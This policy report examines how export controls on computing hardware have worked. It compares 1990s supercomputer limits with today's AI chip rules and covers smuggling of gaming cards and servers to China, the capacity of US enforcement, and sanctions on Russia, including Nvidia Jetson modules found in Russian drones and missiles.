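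GAO also found that MTOPS had become a poor measure because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 had found that a delivered system's real performance could differ from its MTOPS score by a factor of two.

The auditors were just as critical of how the government justified each rise in the limit. By law, the president had to tell Congress about every militarily significant use of computers up to the new limit. His August 2000 report covered 22 uses, but a study his officials relied on had identified 172. That study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer struggled to find tasks that were extremely important, likely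 to interest a hostile country and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled. They had also asked the government which countries could make good use of such machines, and received few answers.

Technology outpaced the controls in the 1990s, but by 2002 the government was also relaxing them before the technology was common. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS was based on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common. IT World Canada reported that GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one that sold such a server. Officials had relied on computer companies for the forecast, and those companies had an interest in a higher limit.

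Some buyers got round the limits by simpler means. The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a customer was civilian or military. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, and a Hong Kong distributor for the American company Sun sold a computer to a Chinese military institute in Changsha without a licence. The Sun computer went back to the United States in 1997. The IBM computers stayed in Sarov, but after two years of talks Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre.

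Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Congress also required inspections after delivery, but by January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

### Three consumer machines, and the legends about them

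Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, at the end of August 1999. Its performance was above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), so sellers had to give notice before exporting it to about 50 countries, and military buyers there needed a licence. Americans and most allies could buy it freely, although a television advertisement for it falsely claimed that the US government had classified it as a weapon. President Clinton had announced in July that he would raise the notice limit to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law required a six-month wait. Because of this delay, the G4 was restricted until early 2000 even though nobody had meant to control it.

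Japan did restrict exports of Sony's PlayStation 2, but only mildly. In April 2000 the Japanese trade ministry decided that the console and its memory card could have military uses, and required a permit for exports worth more than 50,000 yen. According to press reports, the concern was that the console's graphics processor might help guide a missile. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad freely but needed a permit for two. Foreign customers could still buy the console, which Sony began selling in North America that October and in Europe in November.

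The better-known story is that Iraq bought 4,000 PlayStation 2s for a military supercomputer. It comes from a December 2000 article on the American website WorldNetDaily, which cited unnamed intelligence sources, and no public evidence has confirmed it. The console had only 32 megabytes of memory, and Sony had not yet released the kit that let owners install Linux. The University of Illinois later used that kit to build a cluster of about 70 consoles in 2003, so the idea was feasible on a small scale, but this is not evidence that Iraq had done it three years earlier.

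In 2010 the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, built a supercomputer by linking 1,760 PlayStation 3 games consoles, for tasks such as processing radar images. The system cost about $2 million and had a theoretical speed of 500 trillion operations a second. It also contained 168 separate GPUs and 84 servers to coordinate the work. The consoles supplied somewhat more than half of the total speed, judging by the published figures for their main processors.

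The Air Force is a poor comparison for a smuggler, because it could buy consoles openly and employ specialists to program them. It also depended on Sony, which let owners install Linux on the first PlayStation 3s but left that feature out of a new model in 2009 and removed it from older ones with a software update in April 2010. The laboratory could keep its machines running by not updating them, but it could no longer count on buying suitable replacements. Sony had made the console much less useful for this purpose without any export rule.

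### Two ways to exempt mass-market goods

Governments faced a similar problem with encryption software and ordinary microprocessors, and solved it differently for each. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. But foreign companies could write encryption programs too, and anyone could copy them. In 1998 the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt mass-market products. A product qualifies if shops sell it to the public without restriction, and if customers can install it without much help from the supplier but cannot easily change how it encrypts data. At first the exemption covered only weaker encryption, but the countries dropped that limit in 2000.

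This test depends largely on how a company sells a product. The consumer exemption for chips also depends on marketing, but adds a speed limit. Encryption has no such limit, so a phone keeps its exemption when its encryption improves. Some makers must still send BIS technical details, and sales to embargoed countries remain restricted.

BIS stopped controlling most microprocessor sales and concentrated on certain buyers. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a January 2003 rule that let exporters sell general-purpose processors without a licence to civilian customers in most of the world, including China and Russia. Exporters still needed a licence if the processor was for a military user or purpose in those countries. A shop could therefore sell processors to the public without checking each one's speed. The rule's weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows. A seller who supplies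 a Chinese wholesaler may never learn that the final customer was an army laboratory. Such a rule can deter large companies from knowingly serving military buyers, but it can do little about a buyer who uses a civilian front.

### How far the comparison applies to AI chips

The 1990s limits and today's chip rules share a basic weakness, which is that they apply a fixed number to products that improve every year. The limit for consumer chips has not changed since October 2023, while gaming cards have kept getting faster. The rules also still measure chips individually, so they don't account for how much AI work a buyer could do by linking many exempt ones.

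American companies also dominated chip design in the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1995 that almost all important microprocessors came from American companies or their foreign licensees. That did not make computers controllable, because the companies sold those chips worldwide as ordinary components. Supercomputer makers used the same chips, since only the mass market was large enough to repay the billions of dollars that a new processor cost to develop. AI companies now buy enough chips to pay for separate designs, so a government can restrict the best AI chips without restricting every PC. By the late 1990s, it had become very difficult to restrict the best computers without doing so.

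Buyers also need larger quantities now. Sixteen computers were enough to be useful to a Russian weapons laboratory. The developer of a leading AI model needs thousands of chips, and an order that large is harder to hide or to fill through small resellers.

Whether consumer chips will again catch up with the computing power that controls are meant to restrict depends on the aim of the controls. In the 1990s, the speed needed for a given military task did not rise, and it tended to fall as programmers found better methods. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray computer of 958 MTOPS, and by 2000 a single mass-market processor was more than three times as fast. Consumer chips will likewise become powerful enough for any fixed level of AI ability if they keep improving while better algorithms reduce the computing it requires. But if the aim is to keep China behind the leading developers,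 the computing required also rises, because each new generation of models has used much more than the last. Controls may then keep China from matching the newest models even after consumer chips can run the older ones.

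## Why is a graphics card harder to police than an AI server?

A maker can keep track of an AI server more easily than a graphics card, just as supercomputers were easier to track than workstations in the 1990s. A server with eight data-centre GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its buyer needs a building with enough power and cooling to run it. A graphics card fits in a backpack, and anyone with a desktop PC might want one. But smugglers have moved large numbers of servers to China too, so only part of the difficulty comes from selling to consumers.

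### How many cards replace one server

Nvidia rates its H100 data-centre GPU at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. Its TPP, the legal measure of speed, is therefore about 15,800. The RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, so about 19 of them match the combined TPP of a server with eight H100s.

Total processing performance (TPP) overstates how well a gaming card can train AI models compared with a server chip. When developers train a model, they usually multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results as 32-bit numbers, which limits rounding errors. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed in this mode. The RTX 5090 does about 210 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 989 trillion, so a buyer needs about 38 cards to match a server with eight H100s. Even 38 cards could not do everything the server can, because the links between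 them are far slower.

In October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one purchase order in the indictment, for 27 H100 servers at about $280,000 each, or $7.6 million in total. If each server held eight GPUs, a buyer would need about 510 RTX 5090s to match the order's TPP and about 1,020 to match its 16-bit speed. If the buyer bought them in shops, investigators would have to find hundreds of receipts instead of one order. Buying in bulk from a distributor would mean fewer sales, but a bulk order is easier to notice.

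Gaming cards used to be a much cheaper way to buy this speed. At the launch price of $1,999, 38 RTX 5090s would have cost about $76,000. Lautier reports in *RTX 5090* that, because of a shortage, the cards now resell for $6,000 to $11,000 each, so 38 would cost roughly $230,000 to $420,000. At those prices, a buyer who can get an H100 server for what the Lui order cost has little reason to choose cards.

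### From the factory to the first buyer

Nvidia knows how many chips of each type it orders, so officials can learn about both products equally well at the factory. Graphics cards become harder to trace than AI servers after Nvidia sells the chips. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build AI servers in modest numbers and often sell them to a named customer. Nvidia sells gaming chips to companies such as Asus and MSI, which mount them on cards and sell the cards to distributors, which supply the shops. Each company knows its own customer but not who will use a particular card.

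Large server orders also attract attention. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites a $120 million order so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site. It also cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap does not prove that any chips went to China, but nobody could make the same comparison for graphics cards in private homes.

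A seller's checks can stop a sale. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million by pretending that the users were in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. But the $120 million order that Nvidia inspected seems to have gone through, since Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled.

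Sellers also have limited reasons to track their chips closely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) explains that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties for unknowing violations but is reportedly reluctant to do so. As a result, the paper argues, companies have an incentive to do only the minimum, and American chip companies often don't know where their chips end up.

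BIS tried to raise that minimum in May 2025 with its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists warning signs and recommended checks for sellers. The warning signs include a customer that has almost no presence online, won't disclose where its parent company is based, or began buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls. BIS recommends that sellers ask a data centre to confirm in writing that it has the equipment to run the servers, and ideally visit the site or send an auditor. It also recommends asking whether the buyer will use the goods, keep them in stock or resell them, and to whom it would resell them.

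The guidance covers the RTX 5090, because the card's TPP is above 4,800, but most of the checks don't suit someone buying a single card, who has no date of incorporation and no data centre to visit. One warning sign covers customers who give only a home address as the place of use, but it applies only if they order more chips than one person would plausibly need. Someone who buys one card for a smuggler therefore raises no suspicion, just like someone who buys one for a home PC.

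### What a shop can check

At the start of October 2026, customers of Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops, reported a new procedure for buying an RTX 5090 or a PC that contains one. The account comes mainly from a Reddit post by a buyer in Tustin, California. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, the buyer had to show government identification and sign a declaration giving an address, the name of the actual user if that was someone else, where the product would be installed and how it would be used. The buyer also had to promise that the card would stay in the United States. Another customer said that a different retailer, Central Computers, had used a similar but longer form the previous summer.

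No law appears to require the declaration. Both TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) and the German site Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* link the declaration to the federal guidance. A shop normally needs no export licence to sell a card to someone in the same country, so BIS has no application to review and often no reason to know about the sale.

The procedure can discourage some buyers. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* suggests that it would stop short-term visitors to the United States from buying a card to resell at home, because they have no American address to give. The article also repeats a Reddit claim that Micro Center will only ever sell each customer one RTX 5090. If that is right, a buyer who wanted the 510 cards in the earlier comparison would need 510 people or many other shops.

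The signed form could also help prosecutors. As Hardwareluxx points out, if a card later turns up in an export case, the form is evidence that the buyer made a false promise. In a criminal case, prosecutors must show that the violation was wilful, and a buyer who signed a no-export pledge can hardly claim not to have known about the restriction.

But Tom's Hardware found that Micro Center's form has no space for the card's serial number. An official who found an RTX 5090 in a Chinese data centre could not match it to a declaration unless Micro Center had recorded the number elsewhere, such as on the receipt. The only penalty on the form is that Micro Center may refuse or reverse the sale. The buyer's promise also doesn't bind the next owner, who may never have seen it. Lautier doubts that networks moving GPUs by the container would buy from a shop in Tustin, in which case most of the people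 in Micro Center's files will be gamers.

### Resale and the border

Once someone owns a graphics card, they can lawfully sell it to another person in the same country, and no public register records the change. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a report based on weeks of interviews in Asia, describes a buyer in the United States who drove around several western states with equipment for testing graphics cards. He removed the GPUs and sent them to Chinese companies, in violation of US law. Even a complete record of first sales would have identified only the cards' original buyers, not him.

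Companies also resell servers, but the buyer needs somewhere to run them. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply. An RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts and works in a home PC.

Customs officers depend heavily on what the exporter declares. In a Texas case described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the defendants allegedly put a fake company's labels on data-centre GPUs and declared them as generic computer parts. In a California case, the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, paid for by companies in Hong Kong and China rather than by the supposed customers. In both cases investigators had to compare the paperwork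 with other evidence, because the declarations looked ordinary.

False declarations can hide either product, but graphics cards are easier to hide among legal shipments. Shops around the world sell them, and most models can be exported without a licence, even to China. A customs officer who opens a box of gaming cards must identify the exact model to know whether the shipment is illegal. Eight-GPU AI servers are less common, and the controls cover almost any recent one with Nvidia chips.

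The United States also has little control over a card once a shop in another country has sold it. If the buyer mails it to China, American law still applies, but the exporting country's customs service may have no similar rule to enforce.

Researchers can sometimes trace data-centre chips through public records, but a private company that buys gaming cards from a market stall may leave no such records. The American research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Using Chinese government records, it also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in roughly the six months to January 2026. These purchases averaged about $30,000 per chip, a typical price for data-centre hardware.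 C4ADS considers its totals too low because it could count only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

### Markets and workshops in China

Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States has restricted. Gamers Nexus found traders, users and repairers in Hong Kong and mainland China who discussed the business fairly openly. In late 2024 Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. They warn that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can easily exaggerate or advertise the same stock twice. Grunewald and Fist express the total as H100s, so the "cards" in these listings may be data-centre products rather than gaming ones.

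Workshops then make gaming cards more useful for AI. A retail RTX 5090 usually has a bulky three-fan cooler, and its power connector is awkwardly placed for a server rack. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of a Chinese factory that solves both problems. Machines remove the GPU and memory chips from the gaming card and solder them onto a slimmer circuit board with a power connector at the end. Workers fit a cooler that suits the airflow in a server. The chip calculates as before, but more cards fit into each machine.

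Small repair shops do similar work by hand. Gamers Nexus visited some that take working parts from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia supplied. The extra memory lets a card hold a larger AI model, which removes one of the main limits of gaming hardware. Gamers Nexus does not consider these shops part of a black market, because they repair whatever customers bring in and only sometimes handle restricted GPUs.

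A rebuilt card is harder to trace because the original board, with its printed serial number, may be thrown away while the GPU goes to a new owner. The chip may still have an electronic identifier, but an inspector would need access to the running machine to read it.

The video shows that at least one factory could convert cards on a production line. It does not show how many cards Chinese companies have converted in total, and TechRadar's evidence for "thousands" is what appears on the factory's shelves. It also does not establish how each card reached China. The RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia made for Chinese customers, uses the same silicon as the unrestricted model, and a workshop could convert that card without smuggling.

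Once in use, a large group of gaming cards is no easier to hide than a server. Nineteen RTX 5090s draw up to about 11 kilowatts, slightly more than the eight-GPU server they match in TPP. An inspector who could enter Chinese data centres would find thousands of cards as easily as thousands of H100s. But Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the American and Chinese governments limit BIS investigations inside China, so American officials have trouble checking for either.

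### Which chips appear in the court cases

Press coverage sometimes mixes up gaming cards and data-centre chips. Hardwareluxx wrote that the hardware in the Lui case included the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The Los Angeles Times' account of the indictment instead names the A100 and H100, both made for data centres. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) also describes the goods as high-end servers. Such servers do not normally contain an RTX 5090, so Hardwareluxx's claim looks like a mistake.

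Information on the chips in the other main cases comes from the Justice Department, Gerut and Epoch AI, except for a Taiwanese case reported in Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

| Case | Goods | Chips named |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas (guilty plea, 2025) | At least $160 million of GPUs, including attempted exports | H100, H200 |
| ALX Solutions, California (arrests, 2025) | Tens of millions of dollars of GPUs | None in the official release |
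| Ho and Li, Florida | 400 GPUs sent to China, two other attempts stopped | A100 sent, H100 and H200 stopped |
| Supermicro employees (charges, 2026) | $2.5 billion of servers | B200 and others |
| English, Kelly and Zheng (arrests, 2026) | Failed orders for 1,250 servers | A100, H100, A800 |
| Lui, California (arrest, 2026) | More than $300 million of servers | A100, H100 |
| Nine people in Taiwan (charges, 2026) | Nvidia GPUs | B300 |

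Every chip named in the table is a data-centre product. Most of the cases are still allegations, although Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty.

The ALX case is the most likely exception, because some press reports said it also involved RTX 4090s. Prosecutors did not name a model in their release, but they cited a description of the chip as "designed specifically for AI applications", which fits an H100 and not a gaming card. Epoch AI lists the case as about 1,600 H100s. The complaint may cover more models than the release, but the case is still weak evidence of a trade in gaming cards.

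### How much computing power smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's total AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up known or alleged cases in which chips left the lawful supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Then they increased it to allow for undiscovered cases, assuming as a central guess that investigators and journalists had found a quarter of the trade. This gave a median of about 530,000.

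For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median was about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the method based on cases.

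The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring but not strong confirmation, because they rely on many of the same news reports and some of the same cases. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that goes undetected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

We can learn little about consumer cards from Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI names only A100s, H100s and B200s in its list of cases. It does not say that it excluded gaming cards, and some of the sellers in its second method may have stocked them, but it does not account for them separately. If smugglers have moved many RTX 4090s and 5090s, the total smuggled computing power could be higher than the estimate.

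By Epoch AI's measure, an RTX 5090 counts as about 0.42 of an H100, so a hundred thousand smuggled cards would add about 42,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of the central estimate. Matching the whole estimate would take nearly 1.6 million cards. No reliable public count exists of how many have reached China.

### The officials who do the checking

BIS is a small agency for this work. Its head told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). That unit enforces controls on all the goods BIS regulates, including firearms and machine tools as well as chips. Kessler, who was asking for more money, said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle. GAO, an independent auditor, had also found signs of strain. It reported in June 2025 that about 9% of BIS's 585 positions were vacant at the end of the 2024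 fiscal year, and that the agency had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

Kessler asked for $301 million and 669 positions for the enforcement unit in the 2027 budget year. The whole agency's budget would rise from $235 million to $450 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Congress decides the final amounts.

The request would also increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. These officials matter most for detecting diversion, because they can visit a foreign company and ask to see the goods. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Six people could visit a few hundred data centres over time, but not all the homes and small businesses that own graphics cards.

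When an export needs a licence, BIS may check the foreign buyer before approving the licence and may inspect the goods after they arrive, according to GAO. A card sold in an American shop has no export licence to prompt either check. The servers in the Lui case had no licence either, because the documents listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, and shipping the servers to those countries didn't require one.

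BIS has had more success with large companies. Kessler reported that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The biggest settlements he named were with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip design software. Both have American offices, detailed sales records and much to lose. A person who resells a few graphics cards has none of these, and the fine might not cover the cost of the investigation.

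### How much of the difficulty is special to consumer goods?

Smugglers of servers and graphics cards exploit many of the same weaknesses. They can ship either product through a country to which exports need no licence, lie about the final user, and sell openly once the goods reach China. More BIS staff in Asia would help enforce the controls on both. Chips that report their own location might also help, although millions of private owners would be harder to enrol than a few hundred data centres.

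Server smuggling, however, appears to depend on a few large operations. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, or nearly 90%. This share may be misleading, because investigators are more likely to notice large schemes and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China. But if it is roughly right, officials can disrupt much of the trade by stopping a few companies.

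Officials have no targets in the retail trade in gaming cards equivalent to those in the AI server trade. They could press Nvidia and its distributors to report bulk orders, which would make it harder to divert cards by the pallet. But shops sell single cards mostly to honest buyers, and checking every sale would inconvenience thousands of gamers for each smuggler caught. Officials would also gain little from intercepting a single card, since it has less than half the computing power of an H100.

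An agency with more leads than it can follow will investigate an order for 27 servers before it looks for someone buying RTX 5090s one by one. That may explain why prosecutors have brought so few cases over gaming cards, but the trade may also be small. The court record cannot show which explanation is right.

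## What happened when consumer electronics were banned outright, as for Russia?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted exports of most electronics to Russia, eventually including ordinary PCs, graphics cards and many phones. Officials no longer had to distinguish gaming chips from data-centre chips, because they meant to block nearly all electronics exports. Russia's recorded imports of the parts it most needed for weapons fell by more than half in value. But traders kept supplying Russia through other countries, often at a higher price, and Ukraine has found American AI modules in Russian drones and missiles.

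### What the bans covered

The first American restrictions took effect on the day of the invasion. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia* (2022) adopted a general policy of refusing licences. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, noted that the new licence requirement covered computers, electronics and telecoms equipment that companies could previously export to Russia. In March the EU added a ban on luxury goods to its main sanctions law, *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*. The US and EU later extended their lists to more ordinary products.

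| Date | Government | New restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | US | Computers, electronics and telecoms equipment on the main control list |
| 15 March 2022 | EU | Luxury goods, usually above €300 an item |
| 24 February 2023 | US | Phones above $300 wholesale, computer parts, household appliances |
| 19 May 2023 | US | All machinery, computers, electrical equipment and instruments |
| 12 June 2024 | US | 522 more product codes, and tighter terms for consumer devices |
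| 24 February 2025 | EU | Game controllers used to fly drones |

The term "luxury goods" covered some modest products. Skadden's *US Commerce Department Expands Export Restrictions Targeting Russia and Belarus* (2023) mentions hair dryers and microwave ovens among the 276 items that BIS added to its luxury list in February 2023. News Agency of Nigeria's *U.S. bans export of smartphones valued at more than $300 to Russia* quotes the rule's $300 limit for phones, which was low enough to catch many mid-range models. Under the EU ban, customs officers take an item's value from the export declaration, according to official guidance in *Luxury Goods* (2023), so they must judge whether the exporter declared an honest price.

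In May 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2023) required a licence for every good whose customs code falls in three chapters of the tariff, instead of for individually chosen products. Phones and laptops were now on both the industrial and the luxury list, so a phone worth less than $300 needed a licence too. BIS argued that covering whole chapters would make it easier for companies to comply. It expected the 1,224 added codes to produce only about 125 more licence applications a year.

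A list of customs codes is much simpler to enforce than a performance limit for chips, because nobody has to calculate a chip's TPP or decide how its maker marketed it. BIS explained in its February 2023 rule that officials can compare the code on an export filing with the list, and a match means that the shipment needs a licence. But an exporter can still enter a false code. In its June 2024 rule, BIS extended the ban to every code in 18 more chapters, partly to stop exporters from reclassifying restricted products under similar codes that needed no licence.

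The three chapters in the May 2023 rule do not include games consoles, which the customs tariff groups with toys. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo had already stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022. The EU's later measure concerned controllers, whose joysticks Russian soldiers used to pilot drones. Controllers have no significant computing power. Meduza's *E.U. adopts 16th sanctions package against Russia* (2025) notes that earlier reports had described the measure as a ban on consoles, but the law firm Ashurst lists only controllers.

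### What private buyers could still receive

An exception called *Consumer Communications Devices (CCD)* still lets American companies send consumer computers, tablets and phones to private individuals and independent non-governmental organisations in Russia, but not to the Russian government, senior officials or employees of the defence ministry. It defines consumer goods by how shops sell them, much as the encryption rules define mass-market products. CNAS observed in 2022 that the exceptions for Russia were mostly meant to protect personal communications and commercial flights.

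The exception also covered separate graphics cards until June 2024, when BIS withdrew it for graphics cards, disk drives, memory and network equipment going to Russia. A company may now send a suitable laptop to a private person in Moscow but not a graphics card for that person's PC. American and EU rules also let travellers take their own phones and laptops into Russia.

These exceptions work only if the recipient is who the exporter thinks they are. A private buyer can resell a laptop or give it to someone in the army, and American officials have no practical way to inspect it in Russia.

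### How Russia kept goods coming in

Western companies could also have used Russian law against unofficial imports. A trademark owner can normally stop traders from importing even genuine goods without its consent. Even if it had left Russia, Apple could in principle have sued a shop that bought iPhones in Dubai and sold them in Moscow.

Russia removed that obstacle within weeks. Fortune (2022) reported that the prime minister had announced that retailers could import branded goods without the trademark holder's permission, a practice called parallel importing. The trade ministry's list of eligible goods came into force on 7 May 2022. Sojuzpatent's *Parallel Import for Selected Products Allowed as of May 7, 2022* (2022) explains that brand owners could no longer sue over listed products first sold lawfully outside Russia. *List of Goods for Parallel Import is Amended* (Malakhov and Eremin,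 2023) reports that in March 2023 the ministry added electrical devices from Apple, Dell and Sony, and products from Nintendo and Valve in the games console category.

The Russian law applies only in Russia, so a trader in Dubai who sends a restricted American phone to Moscow may still break US law. Because the importer in Moscow faces no penalty at home, Western officials can act only against traders, carriers and banks in other countries.

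TASS, the Russian state news agency, later reported that the ministry planned to shorten the list for electronics and some other goods, because companies from Russia and friendly countries had largely replaced Western ones. The ministry has an interest in claiming success, but shops can easily replace a Western phone with a Chinese one.

### What happened to trade and prices

The most detailed trade studies cover military components, not phones or consoles. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russian weapons, including chips, navigation equipment and machine tools. Comprehensive Russian customs data are not available after 2023, so the institute adds up the exports to Russia that other countries report (KSE Institute, 2026).

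Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that these imports fell by more than half in value and stayed low for an extended period, even though Russia's demand had risen as it expanded its arms industry. Direct sales from the countries that imposed controls almost disappeared, and China's share of the imports rose from 25–30% to 75–85%. Part of the fall came from companies that withdrew to avoid any risk of breaking sanctions, and a narrower rule might not have prompted them to do so.

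The true fall may be smaller. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that their data cover 97–98% of Russia's imports of these goods, but they have no data from the United Arab Emirates and only partial data from Hong Kong, both suspected transit points. Their figures also leave out goods that exporters never declared as going to Russia.

For most kinds of goods, Chinese suppliers took over some or all of the trade. For processors and other integrated circuits, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Hong Kong took over instead. They infer that these could still be mostly chips from the sanctioning countries, sent by a different route. KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production* reports a similar pattern for January to October 2023, when almost half of Russia's imports of battlefield goods came from companies based in the sanctioning countries, through third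 countries. Most were made elsewhere and passed through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

Trade data rarely show which shipments were diverted. Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates import far more of these goods than Russia does, so the extra shipments are hard to tell apart from normal sales. Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions* quotes a Ukrainian official as saying that at least €47 million of sanctioned goods were shipped through Hong Kong from January 2024 to February 2025. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little sign of large-scale diversion in Kazakhstan and Russia's other customs partners, apart from a rise in network equipment.

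Estimates of the extra cost depend on the comparison. By 2025 Russia was paying Chinese suppliers about four times what their other customers paid, a mark-up of about 300%. But its mark-up over the average world price, across all these goods, was below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined. Both figures can be right if Chinese suppliers charge their other customers less than the world average. For example, if those customers pay $10 for a part, the world average is $30 and Russia pays $40, the mark-up is 300% by the first measure and 33% by the second.

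Neither figure measures the effect of sanctions alone. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, and one customs code can include both cheap and expensive chips, so Russian buyers may have chosen more expensive ones. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the price differences.

In December 2023 the US government threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. The premium did not rise immediately, but the threat could still have reduced quantities or slowed deliveries without changing the price. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites research that sanctions made international payments very costly or nearly impossible for the targeted Russian banks. Such problems probably delay shipments, but the KSE price and trade figures do not measure delivery times.

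Vlasyuk, a legal researcher at the KSE Institute, and her co-authors proposed that banks help monitor trade in controlled goods and block illicit payments. A bank might question a large invoice for processors from a newly founded company, but it would have much less reason to question a card payment for two laptops in a shop in Dubai.

### AI modules in drones and missiles

Ukrainian and independent investigators have found small American AI computers from Nvidia's Jetson line in several Russian weapons. Each is a circuit board that combines a processor, a GPU and memory. Robot makers and hobbyists use them to analyse camera images. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a Jetson module that lets the Lancet-3 attack drone find and track objects.

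Ukrainian military intelligence later reported newer Jetson Orin modules in two other drones. One was an upgraded Geran-2, Russia's version of an Iranian design, according to Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. The other was the V2U, which can search for and select targets by itself. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain* reports that the V2U's module was inside a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203. A Russian buyer could therefore have ordered the finished Chinese product without approaching an Nvidia distributor.

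In August 2026 Ukraine reported finding another module in the wreckage of an S-71M cruise missile. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) quotes the intelligence service's call for tighter sanctions. According to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, the module was a 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX, which Nvidia released about a year after it closed its Russian offices in 2022. It therefore cannot have come from stock Russia bought before the ban. Nvidia responded that many resellers offer used Jetsons.

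Ukraine is a party to the war and wants stricter sanctions, so its reports need some caution. But it has published physical details that others can check, such as the chip markings that HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matched to the Jetson range. The evidence that another drone, the Molniya, uses a Jetson is weaker, and TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes the connection as speculation.

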